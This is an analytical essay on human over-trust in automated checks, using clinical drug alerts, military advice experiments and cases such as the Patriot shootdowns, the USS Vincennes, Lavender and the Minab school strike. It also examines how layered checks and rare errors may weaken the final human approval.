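The override rate is also a poor guide to how well an officer judges flags. Suppose two officers each override 94 of the 114 flags. The first reads them all and dismisses 90 false flags and four correct ones. The second dismisses flags at random, on average 81 false and 13 correct, and so lets through more than three times as many wrong targets with the same override rate. A commander can tell them apart only by looking at their override rates for correct and false flags separately.

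Written reasons for overrides help somewhat. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examines an alert about treating high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, most commonly because they said they would measure the blood pressure again. That reason is sound if they did measure it again, but choosing it from a menu takes one click and doesn't prove they did. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95 percent of alerts, and that the records contained no reason for 38 percent.

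In *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox (2020) interviewed 23 doctors, nurses and pharmacists at a large English hospital. Interviewees said they had become complacent because they expected the system's safety measures to catch their errors, but they also dismissed its warnings without thinking. One junior doctor described getting used to the warnings and continuing to click them off. People can therefore trust a program too much when it gives no warning and ignore it when it does, which leaves them with very little protection.

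All five studies that looked for harm in Poly and colleagues' review linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects. The total harm is hard to estimate, partly because of how people classify errors. Wachter told AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, that when someone ignores an alert after 57 others that day, people might not think of the result as harm from technology. An investigator of a mistaken strike, such as the one at Minab, could likewise blame a dismissed warning on one officer's carelessness without asking how many false warnings that officer had seen.

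Officers who review target flags probably have fewer good reasons to override them than clinicians have to override drug alerts. A doctor often knows things about a patient that aren't recorded in the software, whereas an officer may know nothing about a building beyond what is in the folder. Checking a flag properly may also take much longer than reading a drug alert, so officers could be more tempted to dismiss it.

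## Experiments on advice in military target identification

Few experiments on over-trust have used military tasks, and most of those test advice rather than clearances. In the advice experiments, a participant decides whether something is an enemy, is told the judgment of a machine or a human analyst, and may then change their answer.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The cadets volunteered in May 2025 from a compulsory international relations course, for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers drew the public sample from a 2022 survey, keeping only people aged 25 or under who had attended university, to match the cadets.

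Participants had to say whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. They began with five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten real rounds followed, five easier and five harder, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the easier rounds the features were partly hidden, but participants could still work out the answer. In the harder rounds one feature was completely hidden.

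After participants gave each first answer, an adviser usually offered an opinion. The survey described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The computer chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong. These three factors made eight conditions. In a ninth condition, participants read that their team could not reach them, and they had to keep their first answer.

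| What the figure measures | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched answers, in the main comparison | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched answers, in the descriptive tables (rounds with advice) | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where that advice was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
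| "Rejected" right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first two rows should measure nearly the same thing, but the second row's figures are about twice as high, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain why. Including the rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch, would lower the cadets' 14 percent only to about 12. On either measure, the cadets switched roughly 60 percent as often as the public.

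Switching was sometimes correct, because the advice was sometimes right. The fourth row best shows how often bad advice misled people, since it excludes the rounds in which the advice was right. The cadets made only 20 such switches, so their 8.3 percent has a wide margin of error, from about 4 to 12 percent.

Even the fourth row understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because it includes participants whose first answer was already wrong. They agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. During practice, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were equally accurate, cadets gave up a right answer about 11 percent of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the public about 35 percent.

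A score of 52 percent on a question with two possible answers is barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice, so some of the public's switching may have been sensible. But the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI, so skill probably does not explain all of it.

Researchers call the rejection of good advice algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected a correct identification before shooting down an airliner. The researchers conclude that aversion was more common than automation bias, but the high figures for both groups in the last row cannot show this, because they include people who had no need to switch. About half of the advice was right, so a cadet who got every answer right and never switched would count as rejecting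 right advice in half of all rounds. The cadets' 44.4 percent means that they "rejected" nearly nine in ten pieces of right advice, and many of them must already have given the right answer and kept it.

The researchers say they cannot prove that training made the cadets more sceptical of AI. The cadets were also more likely to be male and to study science or engineering, and they took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become common. Defense One nevertheless reported the study as good news that cadets "can be trained" to be more sceptical.

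### The effect of a label

The cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it described the adviser as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. In the young public sample, the description of the testing also made little difference (11.7 percent against 11.4 percent). Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, meaning that the cadets' trust in a system matches its accuracy.

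But in this experiment the description had nothing to do with accuracy. Whichever description it showed, the computer chose at random whether to give right or wrong advice. The "extensively tested" adviser and the other one were therefore both wrong about half the time, no better than chance.

The cadets may even have got fewer answers right by deferring more to the tested adviser. When random advice contradicts someone who is right 77 percent of the time, the advice is wrong 77 percent of the time. Switching would help a cadet only if they knew which of their own answers were likely to be wrong.

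The cadets could not find out that the label meant nothing, because they got feedback only in practice. It was reasonable for them to prefer a well-tested system, since outside a survey such a system is usually more accurate than an untested one. The experiment shows that a few words of assurance can nearly double how often future officers change their minds, even when the words mean nothing. It does not show that their trust was calibrated, which would require an experiment in which accuracy varied and trust followed it. The label added about four switches in every 100 rounds, so it made no difference in most rounds.

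Approvers see labels like this too. A tick beside "no-strike list" tells them that someone else has done the work, and it may reassure them whether or not the check worked that day. A label can also outlast the conditions that justified it. If a program was labeled "extensively tested" after trials on airfields in open desert, it may still carry that label when a headquarters starts using it in towns.

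### People who know a little about AI

The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, in which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, much as beginners in many subjects overrate their own understanding.

The researchers scored each participant's background in AI using a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores switched answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with middling scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. If officers follow the same pattern, a brief introduction to AI could make them defer to it more.

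The fall in switching among the highest scorers is less certain than the size of the survey suggests, because three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 and only 25 people answered both quiz questions fully correctly. The curve also counts both good and bad switches, so a peak in switching is not necessarily a peak in over-trust.

Horowitz and Kahn also examined switches between right and wrong answers by people who had done badly during practice. About half of these switches were improvements among people with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most. Since the advice was random, the second group must have been better at telling when to take it, perhaps because they compared it with the picture.

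### Random advice on whether to fire

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission in which wrong advice was much more persuasive. In the first experiment, 135 people watched a series of eight pictures, each shown for about two thirds of a second with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

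The robot told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, and the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. When the robot disagreed, participants still reversed their answer 58 percent of the time. In those rounds, their accuracy fell from about 72 percent to 54 percent.

The 58 percent is far above the roughly 11 percent for cadets, although it also includes cases in which the first answer was wrong. People in the drone task had only a fading memory to rely on, while the cadets could compare visible features with a guide. Participants who deferred to the robot had also felt less sure of their first answer than those who kept it. An approver with good photographs in the folder is more like the cadets, while one who sees only a line of text about the building has nothing to look at again, like the people in the drone task.

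The robot's agreement also raised confidence, by an average of 16 percent among participants who kept their answer, even though the robot agreed and disagreed at random. Clearances usually confirm what people already think, because analysts nominate the target before the software checks it. A worthless check could therefore make a headquarters more confident in a bad target without changing anyone's mind.

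Advice can also influence judgements that have no agreed right answer, such as many judgements of proportionality. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human assistant, which helped with tasks such as target validation. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing civilians, and 30 of the 62 changed their choices in that direction. It then gave the opposite advice, and 28 of those 30 changed their choices again.

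No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. About the same share of cadets changed their answers after advice from the robot (49 percent) as from the human (48 percent). Kahn and colleagues also found little difference in how cadets responded to AI and human advisers. Some of what looks like over-trust in machines may therefore be a more general readiness to take advice.

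### Experiments with serving personnel

Serving personnel may be more suspicious of AI than cadets, who have not yet commanded anyone. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close copy of a real AI targeting system and tested how it affected decisions. The abstract, reproduced in security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding explanations of the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

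This is the best evidence against the idea that soldiers accept whatever a machine proposes. But a reader who commented on Schneier's post pointed out that the experiments compared AI with human analysts. Officers could therefore trust an AI's recommendations less than an analyst's and still approve too many of both. Another reader wondered whether the personnel behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them.

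Distrust of strike recommendations also may not extend to clearances, such as a finding that no hospital is near the target. An officer who doubts a recommendation can play safe by refusing it, but playing safe with a clearance means doubting the software and searching further, which takes work. The same officer might therefore be wary of recommendations and too trusting of clearances.

Other military experiments are harder to weigh. The Australian Army Research Centre describes one that put participants in realistic simulations and recorded their choices about lethal force. The researchers suggest that people may sometimes ignore an AI system's data entirely. M. L. Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automation, worked on software for redirecting the US Navy's Tomahawk missiles. A test of a simple decision aid for that job showed a potential for automation bias, and more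 automation did not necessarily improve controllers' performance.

An experiment by Graybeal, a psychologist at a US Army research centre, is closer to the approver's situation because soldiers had the machine's output while they were still searching. They looked for threats in scenes with accurate cues, cues that pointed slightly off target, or no cues. Cues helped substantially, but imprecise ones had negative effects. However, these cues showed soldiers where to look, so they differ from a clearance, which suggests that there is nothing to look for.

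### The missing experiment

No published military experiment seems to test a clearance the way an approver receives it. In the aircraft, drone and imaginary-war tasks, participants formed their own view before they got advice. An approver may see the clearance first and never form an independent view. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could detect commission errors but not omission errors, which are the main danger with a clearance.

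Participants in those experiments also had to change an answer to follow the machine, whereas an approver can follow a clearance without doing anything further. Both differences probably make over-trust look rarer in the experiments than it would be with clearances.

A direct test would randomly assign serving officers to four groups and give them all the same invented target folders. One group would see no automated check. To compare explicit and silent passes, a second would see a green tick before opening each folder, and a third would see a map with no warnings. A fourth would record a decision first, then see the tick and have a chance to revise.

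Some folders that the software had cleared would contain errors. A few would be errors it should have caught, such as a listed school with slightly wrong coordinates. Others would be outside the scope of the check, such as an unlisted clinic with patients queuing outside in a drone image.

The unlisted clinics would provide the clearest evidence, because a search of the list gives officers no reason to stop looking for them. If the officers who were first shown a tick found fewer of these clinics than the officers who saw no check, the first group would be over-trusting the clearance. The researchers should also count how many sound targets each group rejected, because an officer who rejected every target would catch every error.

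The test would not need many people. Suppose officers find half of the unlisted clinics without a clearance and 35 percent with one. The researchers would need about 170 reviews of such folders in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If each officer reviewed four, each group would need 43 officers, or somewhat more because one officer's reviews tend to resemble each other.

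Making the errors realistically rare would be harder. In the earlier invented example, only 4 of 886 cleared targets were wrong. At ten minutes per target, an officer would need almost 150 hours to review them all. An officer could review 40 folders in a working day, but if four of them contained errors, officers would keep finding errors and probably become more careful than they are at work. The researchers could give some officers a long run of sound targets first, to see whether they had become less careful by the time the first error appeared.

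Researchers could also shorten the time limit partway through an experiment. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez, Cummings and colleagues changed the time requirements towards the end of a simulated mission in which people matched missiles to targets. Doing the same with target folders would show whether time pressure makes officers rely more on a clearance.

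Such an experiment is feasible, because *Black Box Warfare* has already copied a targeting system and recruited about ten times as many personnel as this test would need.

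## Military cases in which people trusted or bypassed automated checks

Real strikes are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody can repeat a strike without the software to see what the officer would have decided. An inquiry may establish what the screen showed and what the officer did without making clear whether the officer over-trusted the machine.

### Patriot crews in Iraq, 2003

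Patriot is a US Army air defence system. It uses radar and software to track objects in the sky and classify them as aircraft or missiles, and it can fire at them with or without a person's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the three airmen aboard.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and it seemed to be heading for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. They sent a signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, got no reply, and fired.

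The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the signals it could have used to query the aircraft. The crew took the lack of an answer to mean that the object was not friendly, but a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would not have answered either.

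The board also found that the Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that its software had misidentified as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, explains that the crew had set the system to fire automatically and was relying on the launchers being on standby to prevent a launch. When headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, the system fired. On this account, nobody decided to shoot at that particular object, so the case is less relevant to people who approve targets one at a time.

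A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It concluded that because the designers had expected heavy missile attacks, the system was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software. But Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would have mislabelled about four aircraft, and roughly three in ten of its missile labels would have been wrong. With the same error rate, a much smaller share of the labels would be wrong during a heavy missile attack, because many more of them would be for real missiles.

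John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for the Army since the system's early years, investigated the human role in the shootdowns. A general had asked him to look into "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley agrees that crews trusted the system too much, but he mostly blames the Army for handing much of the work to software and then training crews with repetitive drills, which did little to help them recognise when the software was wrong.

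The evidence for over-trust is strong for the Army as an institution, because it had years to test the classification rules and adapt its training. It is weaker for the crew that shot down the Tornado, who made a further check and believed a missile was about to hit them. An officer approving a strike on a building usually has much more time, and therefore much less excuse for accepting an automated label.

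### The USS Vincennes, 1988

The crew of the US Navy cruiser Vincennes made nearly the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation and compared the crew's accounts with data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members had told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. Fogarty suggested that stress had led them to unconsciously distort the data to fit what they expected to see.

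Earlier, a crew member had also reported a military code that the US associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and the crew attributed it to the airliner. Investigators thought the code had probably come from another aircraft, on the ground at Bandar Abbas. An operator had left the identification equipment pointed at the airport as the airliner flew away.

The Aegis system on the Vincennes gave the crew the aircraft's correct altitude, which they misread or misreported, and a military code, which they accepted without finding out where it came from. The large displays did not show altitude, so someone had to read it from a smaller screen, compare it with earlier readings and pass the result on by voice. Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, so Kahn and colleagues slightly oversimplify when they use the case as an example of people rejecting a correct identification by a machine.

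Over-trust in the machine does not explain the false report that the aircraft was descending. The captain might have held fire if he had relied more on the recorded altitude and less on his crew's reports. An officer who distrusts software and relies on colleagues instead does not necessarily make safer decisions when approving targets, because colleagues can also pass on errors, particularly when they all expect an attack.

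The airliner had not answered the ship's radio warnings either, and the captain took its silence as a sign that it was hostile. Some of the warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and its pilots may not have realised that the others were meant for them.

### Twenty seconds for each name

The Israeli system Lavender marked people rather than buildings. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day, and added nothing but a stamp of approval. The main check was apparently to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women.

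This check could catch some mistakes, but not cases where the system had marked a male civilian. According to Abraham's sources, commanders gave general permission to use the lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 percent correct.

Taken at face value, that figure is a reason for more scrutiny. If a ten-minute review again has an even chance of spotting an error, reviewers would prevent one wrong strike for every three hours and 20 minutes of work, compared with about 17 hours when 2 percent of targets are wrong.

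The Israeli military denied this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. In December 2024, The Washington Post reported that the military had loosened a requirement to corroborate Lavender's predictions during the war, and that some soldiers had ignored it. This suggests that practice varied more than the first accounts implied.

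Over-trust in this case is therefore alleged but not established. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of his own work, and other people may have examined the same targets before or after him. Even if he was typical, he may have been following orders to hurry. The commanders' reported decision to act on a list that was wrong one time in ten is a more plausible example of over-trust, although they may have been willing to accept that many mistakes.

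### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, places the attack between about 10:00 and 10:45, during lessons. After the first strike, the principal reportedly moved pupils to an interior prayer room and called their parents to collect them, but the second strike hit that room.

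Iranian state media said that 168 children and 14 adults died in the strike on an Iranian school. In September, Bloomberg published a lower count of more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*).

The missiles seem to have hit their intended target. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and The Washington Post (2026) reported that the school building itself was on a US target list. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported for CNN, in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created the coordinates from old information. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but its preliminary inquiry pointed to a US strike, and Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command,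 testified that the incident "correlated" with one.

The old information had once been right, as satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, and one from December 2025 shows people apparently playing in the yard.

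An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites a Los Angeles Times report. That database, MIDB, relies on people to enter updates by hand, so the correction never reached the record that commanders used. A letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says the school was on "lists of verified targets". If officers saw it described that way, "verified" was an explicit but false sign that the school had passed its checks as a target.

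### The warnings that commanders bypassed

CNN reported on 7 July that the databases had contained warnings. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, CNN's three sources said senior officials received messages that the intelligence on targets in Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency".

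In *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, 袁 (2026) summarizes CNN's report for Xinhua, China's state news agency, and identifies the databases as MIDB and its intended replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). Both carried clear notices that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. Harici, a Turkish news site, adds that the move to MARS was years behind schedule, so official targeting still depended on MIDB.

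Pentagon leaders pressed officers for targets in the last days before the war and for weeks after it began. Staff were short of time, so they first updated the "high-level" targets, mostly mobile ones that posed the most direct threat to US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many "low-level" targets, including Minab, still had old records.

It made sense to start with the launchers, which can move within hours and kill people the same day. But the fixed sites that staff had not reached were also the easiest for commanders to postpone. Under the targeting rules described earlier, a target whose intelligence is too old should come off the list until staff have vetted and validated it again. Commanders could have struck the launchers on the first day and left the compound in Minab until someone had looked at a recent image.

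If CNN's sources are right, commanders overrode a correct automated warning that the earlier checks were no longer good enough. In this respect, they did not trust the machine too much. Alarm fatigue might have made the warning easier to dismiss if it appeared on most Iranian records, but CNN's sources blamed the rush to provide targets.

The commanders may still have trusted the old record too much. Someone who knows a file is ten years old may reasonably assume that a naval base is still a naval base, without considering that part of it could have become a school. But if the commanders recognised that the file might be wrong and took the risk anyway, they acted hastily or recklessly. It is not clear from the public accounts which happened.

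They also leave unclear who saw the warning. A senior commander could have set aside the warnings for a whole group of targets, and the officer who approved this one might then have seen only a name on a list. Or that officer might have seen the warning and approved the strike anyway. Who was at fault and what needs fixing depend on which of these happened.

### What staff expected Maven to flag

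According to Erfan, Bloomberg's sources for its September investigation were officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and staffing cuts. Staff had used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes, a task that had previously taken hours. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the Minab site, but it did not.

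These staff saw no warning in Maven and could have taken that to mean the intelligence was current, which would be a silent pass. They would have misunderstood what Maven checked rather than how accurate it was.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The first statement may well describe the company's duties accurately, but it doesn't show what users thought the software did. If the company and the military both knew that Maven did not look for stale intelligence, somebody needed to tell the people relying on it.

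Bloomberg's account is stronger evidence of a mistaken expectation than of over-trust. Some staff expected a flag, but it isn't clear whether they handled or approved this target, or whether they checked less because of what they expected. An officer with 1,000 targets and a day to finish them might have skipped the same checks even knowing that Maven would not do them.

### Whether the two reports concern the same system

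CNN's sources say that the system warned people about old intelligence, while Bloomberg's say that it did not. The most likely explanation is that they are talking about different software. CNN's report is about warnings in two databases, MIDB and MARS, while Bloomberg's is about Maven, which staff use to plan strikes.

It is not publicly known whether Maven displayed the warnings from the databases. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the alerts CNN reported were in the Pentagon's "target-development platform", which could mean more than one system. CSIS notes that Palantir's documentation lists target management among Maven's basic functions.

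If Maven displayed the warnings, the staff who were waiting for a flag had one in front of them, or a colleague had dismissed it before they looked. If Maven took in the target records without the warnings, the result was worse. Commanders would have bypassed a warning in one system, and officers using Maven would have seen a record that appeared to have passed the check, without anyone intending to mislead them.

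The two failures would need different remedies. Software that shows database warnings more prominently would help officers who never saw them, but it would do little to stop a commander who had read them and decided to go ahead.

### The case for blaming people

Former military officials and others familiar with the operation told Semafor that human error along the whole targeting chain, not AI, caused the school strike in Iran, according to Newser's *Report human error not AI blamed in Iran school strike*. They said analysts missed subtle changes in the satellite images and either overlooked the school or never entered it in US databases. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that a common kind of wartime human error was more likely.

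This is probably right about how the error began. The record was wrong years before anyone used Maven to plan this war, and an officer working on paper could have approved the same target from the same file. If nobody had entered the school in the databases, a search for protected sites would have missed it, like the fictional clinic.

Attributing the strike to human error doesn't rule out over-trust, which is itself a human error. Other human mistakes explain how a school came to be recorded as a military building, and relying too much on the software might explain why nobody noticed in the last few days before the attack.

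Many of these sources also have a stake in who gets blamed. Officials who championed Maven would prefer to blame an analyst, and officers who approved the target might prefer to blame Maven. Most spoke anonymously, so readers can't easily tell which group a source belongs to. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blames AI, but in the article AI is one of several causes.

### The people who were no longer there

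Staffing cuts are another explanation, which does not depend on how much anyone trusted software. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had drastically scaled back the office meant to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. ProPublica interviewed Bryant, a former special operations targeting specialist who was a senior adviser in the civilian protection programme just over a year before the strike. As he watched the news from Minab, he thought about how things might have gone differently.

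According to Bloomberg figures cited by Erfan, the Pentagon cut its civilian harm staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, on Hegseth's orders. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

If a first day produced 1,000 targets and each took ten minutes to look at, ten people would need about 17 hours each to get through them. One person would need about 167 hours, or four working weeks, so even an extremely conscientious official could not have covered the list in the time available.

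These officials would have asked who else was at the site, which vetting does not cover. A painted playground is nearly conclusive evidence that children use a site. Nobody can say whether the full team would have noticed the school, since it would have had many other sites to examine. But the failure is harder to attribute to misplaced trust in Maven because some of the people who might have checked independently had lost their jobs.

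The software could also have influenced the cuts, since leaders who believe that software makes targeting more accurate may feel safer cutting the people who check it. That would be over-trust by the leadership rather than by an approver. Public evidence shows that Hegseth ordered the cuts, but not that he did so because of Maven.

### Changes to Maven

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven the ability to "re-review" the intelligence behind a target for facts that would disqualify it, and for inconsistencies and errors that human reviewers missed. This was one of dozens of changes that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises a later Bloomberg report. Maven can now also flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian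 use. The military has added publicly available information about civilian activity near targets and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

Erfan treats the new feature as a fix for the gap that contributed to the strike. Its addition suggests that Maven previously lacked this check or had a weaker version. But it isn't an admission of fault, because a company may add a safeguard after an accident it did not cause. The feature also makes the staff's old expectation more reasonable from now on. People may check less once they know that an automated second review exists.

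Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags an old record and an analyst removes the target from one list, the error can remain in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) until somebody fixes it there. In 2019, an analyst put the right information in the wrong system, and the same could happen with a flag recorded only in Maven.

### The unpublished investigation

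The Pentagon's report could contain answers to many of these questions, because investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April, which Central Command then kept.

Analysts usually assess the damage from a notable strike in three stages. For this strike, they finished the first two stages within a week. Those stages cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target, and the results indicated that the United States was responsible. But by early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant images and other intelligence, CNN's Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

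Cohen's sources thought the Pentagon was trying to limit the damage to itself. A year earlier, the same kind of review had contradicted President Trump's claims about US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage. The official said the report needed more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

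Cohen's sources said that Central Command had restricted the interview material to a handful of officers. The military knew within days what had gone wrong, but most of the officers still approving strikes in Iran could not see the details. Whatever the reason for the restriction, they lost a chance to learn from the mistake, and approvers seldom get such feedback.

Senators have tried to force the report's release. A Senate defence bill filed in June would withhold much of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until he hands over unredacted investigations of civilian harm, according to AP's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds* (2026). In a July letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), about two dozen Democratic senators demanded the complete report and an unclassified public version by the 20th. Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

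In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. By mid-October the Pentagon had still not released it and planned to withhold it until after the November midterms, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

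## Whether more layers of checks weaken the final approval

If one automated check can make an approver less careful, several checks might leave the final signature worth very little. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Good checks leave few wrong targets, and people miss errors more often when errors are rare.
2. People try less hard when they know that others are checking the same thing.
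3. People watch a machine less closely after it has worked well for a long time.
4. Checks that share the same data tend to fail together.
5. Organisations use the safety that checks add to work faster.

Even if all five are true, they may not show that the process as a whole lets more errors through. It can let fewer through even when the approver gets much worse at catching them.

### Rare errors

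In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searched simulated baggage scans. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Many real searches are for things at least as rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that about three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer. In the invented example of 1,000 targets, the program cleared 886, 4 of them wrongly.

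*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Most compared searches where about half the images held a target with searches where 2 to 5 percent did. People might miss targets more often when they are rare because they get worse at telling a target from its background, or because they want more evidence before they say one is there. Only the demand for evidence changed reliably, and the average change was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

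An approver who rarely encounters a wrong target may therefore see the queue outside the fictional building as clearly as ever, but want more evidence before stopping the strike. This is partly reasonable, because a queue is weaker evidence of a clinic when unlisted clinics are rarer. But missing a clinic would still do enough harm to justify checking the building again.

The size of this effect on approvers is hard to estimate. The program in the example reduces already rare errors from 2 percent to 0.45 percent. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew by about 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference. A rough extrapolation suggests that the program would add less than 0.1 standard deviations.

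But few of those experiments went below 1 percent, where small differences in frequency may matter more. In a game about screening baggage, players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) describes detection as following the logarithm of frequency, so each halving of an item's frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same amount. If approvers resemble these players, they could miss a much larger share of errors when errors become four times rarer.

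Other findings suggest a smaller effect. The shift was almost a full standard deviation larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and approvers seldom learn this. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which may mean that some weak results were never published.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people who seldom see a target get used to answering quickly, and that they missed far fewer targets when they could correct a hasty answer. An approver can usually withdraw an approval before the weapon is released, but only if they notice the mistake. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

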